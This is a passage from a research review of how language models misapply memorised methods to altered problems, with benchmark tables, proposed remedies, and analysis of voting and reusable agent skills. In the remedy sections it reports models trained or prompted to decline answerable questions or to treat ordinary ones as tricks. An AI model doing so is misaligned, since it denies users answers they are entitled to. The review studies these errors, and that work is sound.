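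Whatever the cause, none of these scores measures misapplied procedures, because the original method and answer are still correct for every scrambled problem. A model that recognised a scrambled 2024 AIME problem and recalled its answer would get full marks. Changing the numbers would at least make the old answer wrong, so these rewrites are even easier to solve from memory. GPT-5.4's small loss shows only that it can decode awkward text.

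Golikov and colleagues also ran a side experiment that has more bearing on the worked examples discussed earlier. They asked models to solve several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one response, and marked only the last. All five open models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, did worse when they had solved other problems first. In the models whose attention was measured, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. Huang and colleagues had also found that a random worked example tended to lower scores. But neither result shows the model using a method from an earlier problem, and the extra length alone might lower the scores.

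### Questions whose usual answer is wrong

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests something closer to the error. It has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a rule of thumb that is right in most similar situations but wrong in this one. In one question, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to choose between walking and sailing there. The usual advice for 100 metres is to walk, but the boat has to be at the dock for the repairs.

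The table gives the percentage of answers that each model got right, and the percentage of questions that it got right on every attempt.

| Model | Right answers | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0 | 64.0 |
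| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7 | 24.0 |

Tang describes ten attempts per question, but the totals are out of 300, which means three attempts per question. "Every time" therefore means three out of three, a weaker standard than ten out of ten.

Only some of the categories test for something like a misapplied procedure. The boat question belongs to one of the two hardest categories, where the models averaged 40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got every question in it wrong, and the six newer entries averaged about 53%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 73%. In a similar category, where the obvious arithmetic gives the wrong result, the models averaged 82%. Other categories test different weaknesses, such as missing sarcasm, repeating a common mistake about physics or misjudging what is visible from a given spot.

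Exponential growth was the easiest category, with a score of 95%. Tang suggests that the models' training data included many examples of it, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double every day. If so, the models have learned this trap along with its solution, and the high score is weak evidence of whether they would catch an unfamiliar one.

BrainBench has no paired originals, so it can't show that a model used a particular method correctly before misusing it. It also has no human scores. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people, but some of the answers are debatable. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The listed answer is to call, although many people would search on a phone with mobile data. There are three questions that no model ever solved, and without human scores it's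 hard to know whether the models or the questions are at fault.

Extended thinking added about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Tang also reports large swings within categories, including a loss of 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on physics, and interprets the losses as overthinking. But each category has only 15 answers, from five questions attempted three times each, so a loss of 26.7 points is a difference of four answers, which is too few to conclude much.

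### Getting an easy question right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of late 2026 on a Google set of 544 elementary questions, each belonging to a family of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

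Random errors alone could produce a fall of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Requiring more correct answers in a row lowers the figure further. The stricter score is useful to anyone who needs a model to be right every time, but it doesn't show that the variants cause the errors.

The variants change the wording, objects or layout of a question. They are mostly what this report calls simple perturbations of each other, so the consistency score does not measure misapplied methods.

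A few categories bear on the error. In one, 52 questions require the model to follow strict instructions that go against what it would naturally write. Another 32 questions require it to manipulate symbols purely by rule, ignoring their meaning. Both test whether a model can suppress a habit, though the habit may be a way of writing rather than a solution method. Kelly and colleagues also drew on widely shared failures, including questions with false premises. But visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers, so everything else, including these categories, accounts for about a quarter.

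The test includes only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries, so one wrong answer in twenty attempts was enough. The newest models' high scores therefore don't show that they have overcome a weakness, because the older models may also have answered many of these questions correctly most of the time.

### One changed finding in a patient's history

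Diagnosis is a closer parallel to the two-cars problem. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair repeats most of the first but replaces the findings that pointed to its diagnosis with ones that point to a competing disease. The name refers to the Einstellung effect. Chen and colleagues credit Jonathan Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper on inflexible reasoning in clinical problem-solving with showing the effect in language models.

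One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He has a family history of pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest. In the original version he has had one himself, and the diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the modified version he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and block an artery there, so the diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. The model Chen and colleagues use as an illustration answered pneumothorax both times.

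Their main measure, the bias trap rate, considers only pairs where the model got the original right:

bias trap rate = (original right, and same diagnosis given for the modified case) / (original right)

GPT-5 diagnosed about 2,923 of the original cases correctly. In the modified versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis about 1,516 times, a bias trap rate of 52%. It gave the new diagnosis about 849 times and named a third disease in the remaining 558.

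The table shows the same division for nine of the 17 systems tested. The last three columns, calculated from the published scores, are percentages of the pairs where the model got the original right.

| Model | Originals right | Old diagnosis kept (bias trap rate) | New diagnosis right | Another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
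| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 43 | 28 | 29 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical model) | 15 | 37 | 21 | 42 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical model) | 28 | 54 | 22 | 24 |

Every model in the table kept the old diagnosis more often than it found the new one. The paper is from 2026, but the models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

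Models scored low on the original cases partly because of how Chen and colleagues chose them. They took cases from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients, and kept only those where the estimated probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor were within half a percentage point of each other. A model could easily pick the competitor on such a case. But because the two are so close, swapping a decisive finding should change which is more likely, so it is harder to excuse a model for keeping its first diagnosis.

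The modified cases are less clear-cut than the example of two cars driving apart. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in a young smoker with a family history of the condition, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding. A model that answers "pneumothorax" may have considered the evidence but weighed it poorly. Because a diagnosis is a single label, it also doesn't show whether the model misapplied a procedure or recalled a memorised link between a set of symptoms and a disease.

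Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. A valid pair supposedly had to pass all seven criteria, but one criterion had a pass rate of only 94.3%, so the two figures can't both be right as described. Either way, the physicians approved nearly all the pairs. They didn't attempt the diagnoses themselves, so MedEinst can't show whether doctors would keep the old diagnosis less often than models do.

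GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also checked every pair before the physicians saw the sample. Each model read the modified case with its intended diagnosis, and a pair was kept only if at least two of the three agreed with that diagnosis. But when the same models had to diagnose the modified cases without being shown the answer, they gave the intended diagnosis only 20% to 29% of the time, counting only pairs where they had diagnosed the original correctly. They seem to recognise the right diagnosis more readily than they produce it, although it is also easier to agree with a suggested diagnosis than to make one.

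MedEinst also provides some evidence on whether models miss the change or notice it and override it. A GPT-5 program sorted the errors by what the model had written, and people checked a subset. In just over 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In 43% it mentioned the finding but didn't follow it up, and in 22% it explained the finding away. The paper gives the last two figures as shares of the cases where the model mentioned the finding, but the three add up to 100, so they are presumably shares of all the errors. GPT-5 therefore mentioned the changed finding in nearly two thirds of its errors. If the same holds in mathematics, getting a model to read more carefully would solve only part of the problem.

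### Does a larger model make the error less often?

Chen and colleagues conclude that size doesn't help, and that stronger models may even be more susceptible because they have absorbed the usual patterns more thoroughly. The chart they cite for this plots the bias trap rate against accuracy on the original cases, not against size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the models concerned, so the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can't show whether size helps.

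Comparing models within a family is fairer, and the results are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the bias trap rate falls from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, and is still 43% at 235 billion. The 235-billion-parameter model uses only about 22 billion parameters for any one token, so by that measure it isn't larger than the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Lingshu family, the rate rises from 37% at 7 billion parameters to 54% at 32 billion.

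The larger Lingshu model has a higher bias trap rate than the smaller one partly because the measure counts naming a third disease as escaping the trap. The smaller model did this in 42% of the modified cases, as the last column of the table shows. Counting only the cases where a model chose one of the two competing diagnoses, Lingshu-7B kept the old one 63% of the time and Lingshu-32B 71%, which shrinks the difference from 17 points to 8. GPT-5's figure on the same basis is 64%, almost the same as Lingshu-7B's. These results give little support to the idea that strong models are especially susceptible, but they don't suggest that strong models are less susceptible either.

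Model size also made little difference on BrainBench. GPT-4o and its smaller version tied. The smallest Claude model came within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, but it was less consistent.

A newer generation seems to matter more. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points above GPT-4o on BrainBench, far more than chance would explain with 100 questions. Reasoning models also did much better than GPT-4o on Malek and colleagues' trivialised puzzles in 2025. Newer models may have been trained on questions like those in BrainBench, which could explain some of the gain there. Tang took the categories partly from published lists of AI failures, including a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

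Progress on one test also doesn't guarantee progress on another. Claude Opus 4.6 leads BrainBench, with or without extended thinking, but failed most of Fascendini and colleagues' edited riddles. Models fail both tests by giving the usual kind of response, which is too simple for BrainBench and too clever for the edited riddles. A model that has learned to look for a catch will therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

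### Fewer errors, but a larger share of this kind

Huang and colleagues forecast that memorisation will become the main bottleneck, and this can be true even while models improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older and a newer model each attempt 1,000 modified problems.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, gaps in knowledge and other errors | 300 | 60 |
| Misapplied procedures | 100 | 40 |
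| All errors | 400 | 100 |
| Misapplied procedures as a share of errors | 25% | 40% |

The newer model misapplies a procedure less than half as often as the older one. Its other errors have fallen even more, by four fifths, so misapplied procedures make up a larger share of its mistakes even though users encounter them less often.

The number of misapplied methods can also rise while the rate falls, because a model can only misapply a method it has learned. Suppose the older model has learned the usual method for 500 of the problems and misapplies it on 20% of them, making 100 errors. If the newer model has learned it for 950 and misapplies it on 12%, it makes 114 errors.

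The bias trap rate removes this effect by dividing by the number of originals that a model solved. This matters a good deal for the Lingshu models. The small model kept an old diagnosis in about 5% of all 5,383 pairs and the large one in about 15%, but much of that difference arises because the large model diagnosed nearly twice as many of the originals correctly.

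## What reduces these errors?

A remedy can make a model better at modified problems and worse at ordinary ones, so judging it takes two numbers: the points it gains on modified problems, *g*, and the points it loses on originals, *c*. If a share *s* of the questions a model receives are modified, the remedy changes its overall score by

*sg* − (1 − *s*)*c*

This is positive only if *s* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*).

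Yan and colleagues' "Forced Correct" prompt, which assured models that the wording was accurate, raised scores on the altered text problems by an average of 5.1 points but lowered scores on the originals by 3.2. At those rates, the prompt raises overall accuracy only if more than 39% of a user's questions are altered, which must be rare outside a test. The threshold is 77% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which gained 11 points on the altered problems and lost 37 on the originals. o1 also gained 11 points but lost nothing, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

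The losses occur because the model starts treating ordinary questions as possible tricks, as when Gemini 2.0 Pro disputed whether the coin game was "fair". The guarantee had the same effect with pictures. It raised GPT-4.5's score on altered optical illusions from 18% to 41%, but lowered its score on real ones from 91% to 77%.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which understates how bad misapplied procedures are. They usually look like any other answer, whereas a quibble at least signals doubt to the user.

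### Telling the model to follow the wording

Jang and colleagues tried three hints on Qwen3-32B. Each stated that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions as written. They based the hints on three habits they had seen in the model's reasoning: reading a plain condition in several ways, assuming the user had made a mistake, and attending to only part of the instructions. The table gives p-pass@1, which counts only the attempts where the model understood the conditions.

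| | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered Math-500 | Original Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 33.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 |
| Hint 1 | 45.3 | 81.4 | 46.9 | 88.8 |
| Hint 2 | 38.2 | 76.3 | 42.1 | 88.5 |
| Hint 3 | 41.2 | 74.2 | 37.8 | 90.1 |

The only drop in the table is 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about seven, which is weak evidence for Jang and colleagues' warning that some hints hurt performance on the original problems. The gains on the altered problems are uncertain too, and only the first hint's gains, of about 12 points, are large enough to be clear. Those gains mostly recover accuracy lost to long reasoning. With thinking turned off and no hint, the same model scored 45.1 on the altered AIME problems and 50.5 on the altered Math-500 problems.

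Lee and colleagues tested a hint on altered problems from the same collection. The hint clearly helped the small Qwen3-4B, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed little or no reliable improvement. They suggest that an instruction at the start can correct a model's first reading of the question but can't stop it from returning to the familiar method later in its reasoning. This would be consistent with the behaviour of the model that noted the rabbits' infertility and then decided it was temporary.

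### Showing it other modified problems

Showing models examples of altered problems can also make them more cautious without revealing anything about the question they have to answer. When Yan and colleagues showed the nine highlighted models one unrelated altered problem, their scores on altered problems rose by an average of 3.8 points. Five randomly chosen examples raised scores by an average of 10.3 points. With five examples, o1 improved from 29.9% to 43.9%, still only about half its score on the original problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.3% with one example and 27.8% with five, so the extra four barely helped.

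The comparison measures performance only on altered problems, so *c* remains unknown. Five trick questions in a row could easily make a model treat the sixth as a trick question too.

The examples may also teach models something narrower than general care, namely that some problems have no solution. About a fifth of the altered problems are unsolvable, so roughly two in three random sets of five examples include at least one. Yan and colleagues separately tested the effect of such an example on only the 32 unsolvable problems. The table shows, for each of four models, the percentage of attempts in which the model pointed out that there was no answer.

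| Model | No help | Wording guarantee | One unsolvable example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 46.9 |
| o1 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |

Across the nine models, the example alone added 13.6 points, and the example and the guarantee together added 27.3. For GPT-4o, the combination added far more than the separate gains would suggest. A guarantee that the question is correct may imply that it has an answer, and the example removes that implication. This is a guess, and it evidently doesn't hold for DeepSeek-R1. That model recognised an unsolvable problem in 5 of 160 attempts with neither, 15 with the example and 18 with both.

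### Training on questions that have no answer

Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems rewards only correct answers, so a model has no incentive to say that a question can't be answered. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) added that incentive by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. They rewarded the model for answering ordinary problems correctly and for replying "I don't know" to unanswerable ones. Every question included an instruction to give that reply if the model didn't know the answer.

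In one problem, consecutive whole numbers are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original version the numbers start at 1, so there are 69 of them and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits the starting point, so other answers fit too. A model trained in the ordinary way answered 37, using 18 numbers that run from 27 to 44. The arithmetic is right (the other 17 numbers add up to 602, and 602/17 is 35 7/17), but the question doesn't specify that there are 18 numbers.

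Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 2% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems after ordinary training and 90% after the mixed training. Its score fell from 90% to 85% on the school-level problems of GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on the 2023 AMC, an American school competition, but stayed at 72% on Math-500. With the same mixed training, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still declined only 1% of the unanswerable problems and lost ten points on the AMC.

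Some of this drawback may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that about 13% failed, which is enough to teach a model to give up on some questions it could have answered.

The habit of declining unanswerable questions extended beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, 99% of the time, up from 9%. But the five tests of answerable questions in the comparison were all mathematical, so the 99% may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions.

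In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do something more useful than refuse. Their reward is 1 if the model asks for the missing fact, 0.6 if it gives a formula containing the unknown quantity, and 0.3 if it only declines. Stating an assumption and answering anyway scores −0.3, and silently making one up scores −1. They tested Qwen3-8B on 274 new problems with missing or conflicting facts, using a scale that ranks responses in the same order as the reward. It scored 8.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.6 when prompted to express its uncertainty, and 51.7 after the new training. With that training, it lost 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on the 2024 AIME.

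Tong and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the model learning which answers the test scores highly, because the reward and the test share one scale. Scores rose by similar amounts on two collections of unanswerable problems from other researchers, but Tong and colleagues used the same scale to score those answers.

They also varied the share of training problems with something missing, in shorter runs:

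| Share with something missing | Missing-fact problems | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

Raising the share of such problems in training from 10% to 30% gained 15.5 points and lowered scores on each ordinary test by about 2.5. Raising it again to 50% gained another 9.4 points but lowered ordinary scores by about eight.

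*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found no drop in the share of 450 difficult mathematics problems that models solved at least once in eight attempts. The share went from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model, differences of two and five problems. This measure could miss a decline, because a model that wrongly gave up in seven of its eight attempts at a problem would still get full credit for solving it once.

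All of this concerns a related error, failing to notice that a problem is missing information. The altered two-cars problem includes enough information to show that the cars never meet, so "I don't know" is the wrong answer. A model could become very good at spotting missing information and still add the speeds of two cars driving apart to work out when they will meet.

### Training on problems that need a different method

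The closest to direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems despite misleading hints. The model gained 5.2 points on the hard set of MATH-Perturb and 3.5 on the simple set, with no sign of a trade-off. It hadn't trained on edits like those in the hard set, so the gain there is a case of transfer. But the hard set also requires more mathematics, and a model that had only become better at mathematics would gain on both sets too.

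Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, automatically reversed problems by hiding one of the given numbers and supplying the answer. In a reversed version of the two-cars problem, the solver would know that the cars meet after 30/13 hours and have to find the speed of one of them. Dividing the distance by the sum of the speeds would no longer work as a first step. They trained four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems together with their reversed versions, and compared them with models trained on each original twice. Training with the reversed problems gave the higher score in 17 of 24 comparisons on ordinary tests, mostly by a point or two. This suggests a low *c*, but gives no information about *g*.

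Another approach is to train models to recover from mistakes in their reasoning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), a model had to continue from reasoning that already contained a mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered its score on this task, from 20% to 19%, while training on flawed reasoning raised it to 24% without lowering its score on ordinary problems. Training on errors of logic helped more than training on errors of arithmetic, but only by two percentage points.

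*Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method closest to this problem. A lemma is a proven result that a longer proof can use if its conditions hold. The model receives a lemma and a statement to prove, then writes separate judgements on whether the lemma's conditions are met and whether its conclusion would help. It may use the lemma only if both answers are yes, and training penalises only the judgement that was wrong.

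The hard range problem shows why the first judgement matters. The rule that *x* + 2/*x* is at least 2√2 holds only for positive *x*. At *x* = −1, the expression equals −3. A model that applies the rule to every *x* has chosen a helpful lemma but ignored its condition. It is unclear whether a model trained on this task would keep checking conditions when nobody asks for a separate judgement.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training can also make these errors more likely, because fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of problems encourages it to apply the methods for those problems blindly. Testing this would require training copies of one model for equally long on narrow and broad sets of problems, then comparing them on hard perturbations. Jang and colleagues made looser comparisons, which don't isolate the effect of narrow training. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition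 mathematics, solved more of the altered AIME problems than the general model it came from (34% against 25%), but larger specialised models often did worse than the general models they came from.

### Checking what the method requires

A model could check whether a memorised method still applies by listing what the method requires and testing each requirement against the new question. This would be a better check than only restating the question's conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated both conditions of the hard round-table problem correctly and still gave the wrong answer, 1/12.

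The original solution divides the 10 sets of three neighbouring seats by the 120 possible sets. For that to work,

1. every set of three people must be equally likely, and
2. whether a case counts must depend only on which three people present, not on the order.

The first requirement still holds. To test the second, take the people in seats 4, 5 and 6. If they present in that order, consecutive presenters are neighbours, but if the order is 4, 6, 5, the first two are not. Whether the same three people meet the condition therefore depends on their order, so the second requirement fails and the old method is invalid. The check also shows how to correct the method. Only two of the six orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36.

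In the two-cars problem, putting the answer of 30/13 hours back into the question also exposes the error. The cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other at a combined 130 km/h, so after 30/13 hours they are 600 km apart and have not met. But this check works only if the checker works out the distance afresh from the question. If it reuses the expression from the first attempt, 300 − 130*t*, it gets zero and wrongly confirms the answer.

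There is good reason to run a second pass without showing the model its first solution. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* reports that in 89% of failures on a selected set of mathematics problems, the model committed to something wrong early on and its later checking never corrected it. Telling the model to check its work may not help much. *TopoBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 various kinds of advice on difficult grid puzzles, including an instruction to count the bridges at every island after solving and fix any that broke the rules. It concludes that the model's own way of thinking prevails over such advice. Those puzzles weren't altered versions of famous ones, but a model that ignores instructions to check its work there may well ignore them on other problems.

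Chen and colleagues built the checking into a program instead. Their agent, which runs on Qwen3-32B, lists likely diagnoses and separately records each of the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches the medical literature for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and works out what else should be true if the patient had each disease. A diagnosis gains points for matching findings and loses points for conflicting findings and for expected ones that are missing. In a second stage, the agent also draws on cases it worked through earlier, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes.

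The table divides the results as before. The last three columns are percentages of the pairs where the system got the original right.

| System | Originals right | Old diagnosis kept | New diagnosis right | Another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| With evidence checking | 55 | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| With stored cases as well | 69 | 34 | 35 | 31 |

Both numbers improve here, since the agent also diagnoses far more of the originals correctly. Outside knowledge must explain part of that, because even the version without stored cases searches the literature. The stored cases help a great deal with the originals, but they don't help the agent switch to the new diagnosis when it has diagnosed the original correctly. They make it keep the old diagnosis less often, but it names a third disease more often instead.

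Having several copies of a model discuss a case without a structured check helped less. Chen and colleagues tested two such systems using Qwen3-32B. Compared with the model alone, both systems kept the old diagnosis slightly less often (40% and 42%), but their accuracy on the original cases fell to 30% and 32%, and they got both versions of a pair right less often.

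## How far can answers from reasoning models be relied on?

None of the remedies tested so far eliminates the error, so anyone who uses a reasoning model still has to check each answer. A misapplied procedure is hard to spot because most of the solution is correct. For the altered two-cars problem, a model might write that the speeds add up to 130 km/h, that the cars start 300 km apart, and that 300/130 is 30/13. All three statements are true. The error is the unstated assumption that the gap between the cars is closing.

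A reader who checks each line only against the one before it will find nothing wrong. They have to return to the question and ask what must be true for the division to give a meeting time. Knowing the famous version may even make this harder, because the solution then looks the way they expect, much as the chess players studied by Bilalić and colleagues kept their attention on the familiar checkmate.

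### Asking several times

A common safeguard is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the user asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model has a pass rate of *p* on a problem, its attempts are independent, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. A vote of five is right if at least three attempts are right, which has probability

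10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.75, this is 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237, or about 90%. For *p* = 0.4, it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 32%. With more attempts, the first figure rises and the second falls.

| Pass rate | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

The first row fits o1-mini on the floor equation, which it solved in 15 of 20 attempts, answering "10 and 13" in the other five. Voting across attempts would have helped in that case, but it cannot help with the 57% of altered RoR-Bench problems that o1 failed in all five attempts.

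The last row assumes that the wrong attempts all give the same answer. If they all gave different answers, two correct attempts out of five would be enough to win the vote, and with a 40% pass rate the vote would be correct about 66% of the time. Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, but a misapplied method tends to produce the same one each time, because each attempt performs the same steps on the same numbers.

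Agreement between repeated attempts can mislead the user. If each of five independent attempts has a 40% chance of being right, and all wrong attempts give the same answer, then all five are wrong 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and all five are right 1% of the time (0.4⁵). A unanimous answer is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be wrong as right. Disagreement is more informative because at least one attempt must be wrong.

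Reasoning seems to make wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 responses on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The practical harm was smaller than it might seem, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

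*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models on hard science problems, voting among several answers lowered the chance of a correct answer on most of the problems. The level of agreement among a few attempts didn't reliably identify those problems.

Varying the prompt or the model might seem to solve this, since different approaches should make different mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested varied prompts in competition mathematics. It estimates how many independent votes *N* attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

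*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight attempts are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent attempts. Instructing the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't work, though it should have lowered the correlation and improved the vote.

Different models can also make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, and the study tested legal knowledge rather than choice of method. Still, the result shows that a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

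### Solved cases that look like the question

Many systems search a library of solved cases and add the closest match to the prompt. Huang and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.986 in such a search for the hard perturbations. An original in second place scores only half as much as one in first, so at least 271 of the 279 originals came first. For the simple perturbations, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.995. The search therefore finds the original almost as reliably when the original's method fails as when it works. A real library would contain many more problems, but the other close matches would probably be versions of the same one.

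Retrieving an unsuitable solution doesn't always do harm. Retrieving the exact original problem slightly raised most models' scores on the hard set, but the closest matches from a library of solved problems lowered the scores of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested. They also tried a safer procedure, in which the model writes down how the example and the question differ, extracts any useful strategy, and then solves the question without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on the 2025 AIME with this procedure, compared with 34% when given no example.

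The same risk arises with agents, which are programs that let a model use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agents often keep written procedures, called skills or memories, for reuse. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most systems pass on stored experience without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) looked at tasks that coding agents solved without stored memories but failed with them. Some failures came from memories that resembled the task only superficially, and others came from applying good practices that the task's requirements ruled out.

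*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of 98 public skills for software engineering. Agents attempted ten tasks per skill, with and without it, in four combinations of model and agent program, which made 3,920 pairs of attempts. On average, the skills raised the share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit and two did significant harm, but chance alone could produce about five such results among 98 skills. The two largest effects, a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of 17.0, are less likely to be due to chance because each went in the same direction in all four combinations.

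One failure shows how a stored procedure, or skill, can override a task's instructions. The task asked for four files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for nearly the same kind of file, but placed it in the folder from which GitHub, a code-hosting site, runs a project's automated jobs. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. When given the skill, it put the files under the template's folder and failed 14 of the checks.

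Stored instructions can also go out of date. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) covers 105 software releases, each of which made some stored instructions wrong. The old instructions still load and read as well as before, so nothing warns the agent. Six leading agents had to correct the instructions using the list of changes in each release. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that combines the share of outdated lines they changed with the share of their changes that were necessary. The score doesn't measure how many tasks would fail if an agent followed the outdated lines.

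*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) suggests a possible remedy, which is to leave details that may change out of a saved method. In the paper, an agent played games without instructions and saved what it learned as short programs. In one game, the control that brings two markers together on level 4 works in reverse on level 5, then reverses again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used the level-4 direction on level 5 and failed. In two runs it then rewrote its program so that it had to supply the direction each time, and on level 6 it found the right one within a few actions. In the third run it only replaced the stored direction, and it made the same mistake on level 6.

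The two-cars method could store its assumption in the same way. Let *d* be +1 for a car driving towards the other and −1 for a car driving away:

*t* = 300 / (60*d*₁ + 70*d*₂)

Using this formula requires checking which way each car is going. If the cars drive away from each other, the denominator is −130, and the negative time shows that they won't meet. It is not known whether storing methods like this would help a language model with word problems. The agent in the game also had the advantage of seeing the markers move the wrong way, whereas an answer of 30/13 hours looks reasonable even when it is wrong.

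Other results are more reassuring. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small Qwen3 model a shopping routine that picks the cheapest item in each category and adds up the prices. In one task, a $5 discount brought a more expensive pair of items down to $7, while the pair picked by the routine cost $8. The model chose the discounted pair whether or not it had the routine. None of the errors Cao predicted appeared in 32 runs, eight of which had no routine. This may be because the prompts were short and stated every relevant fact plainly. Procedures that still fit can also be very useful. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that memories built from 16 training tasks raised success on 86 new ones by nine to 17 points.

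### Can fragile answers be predicted?

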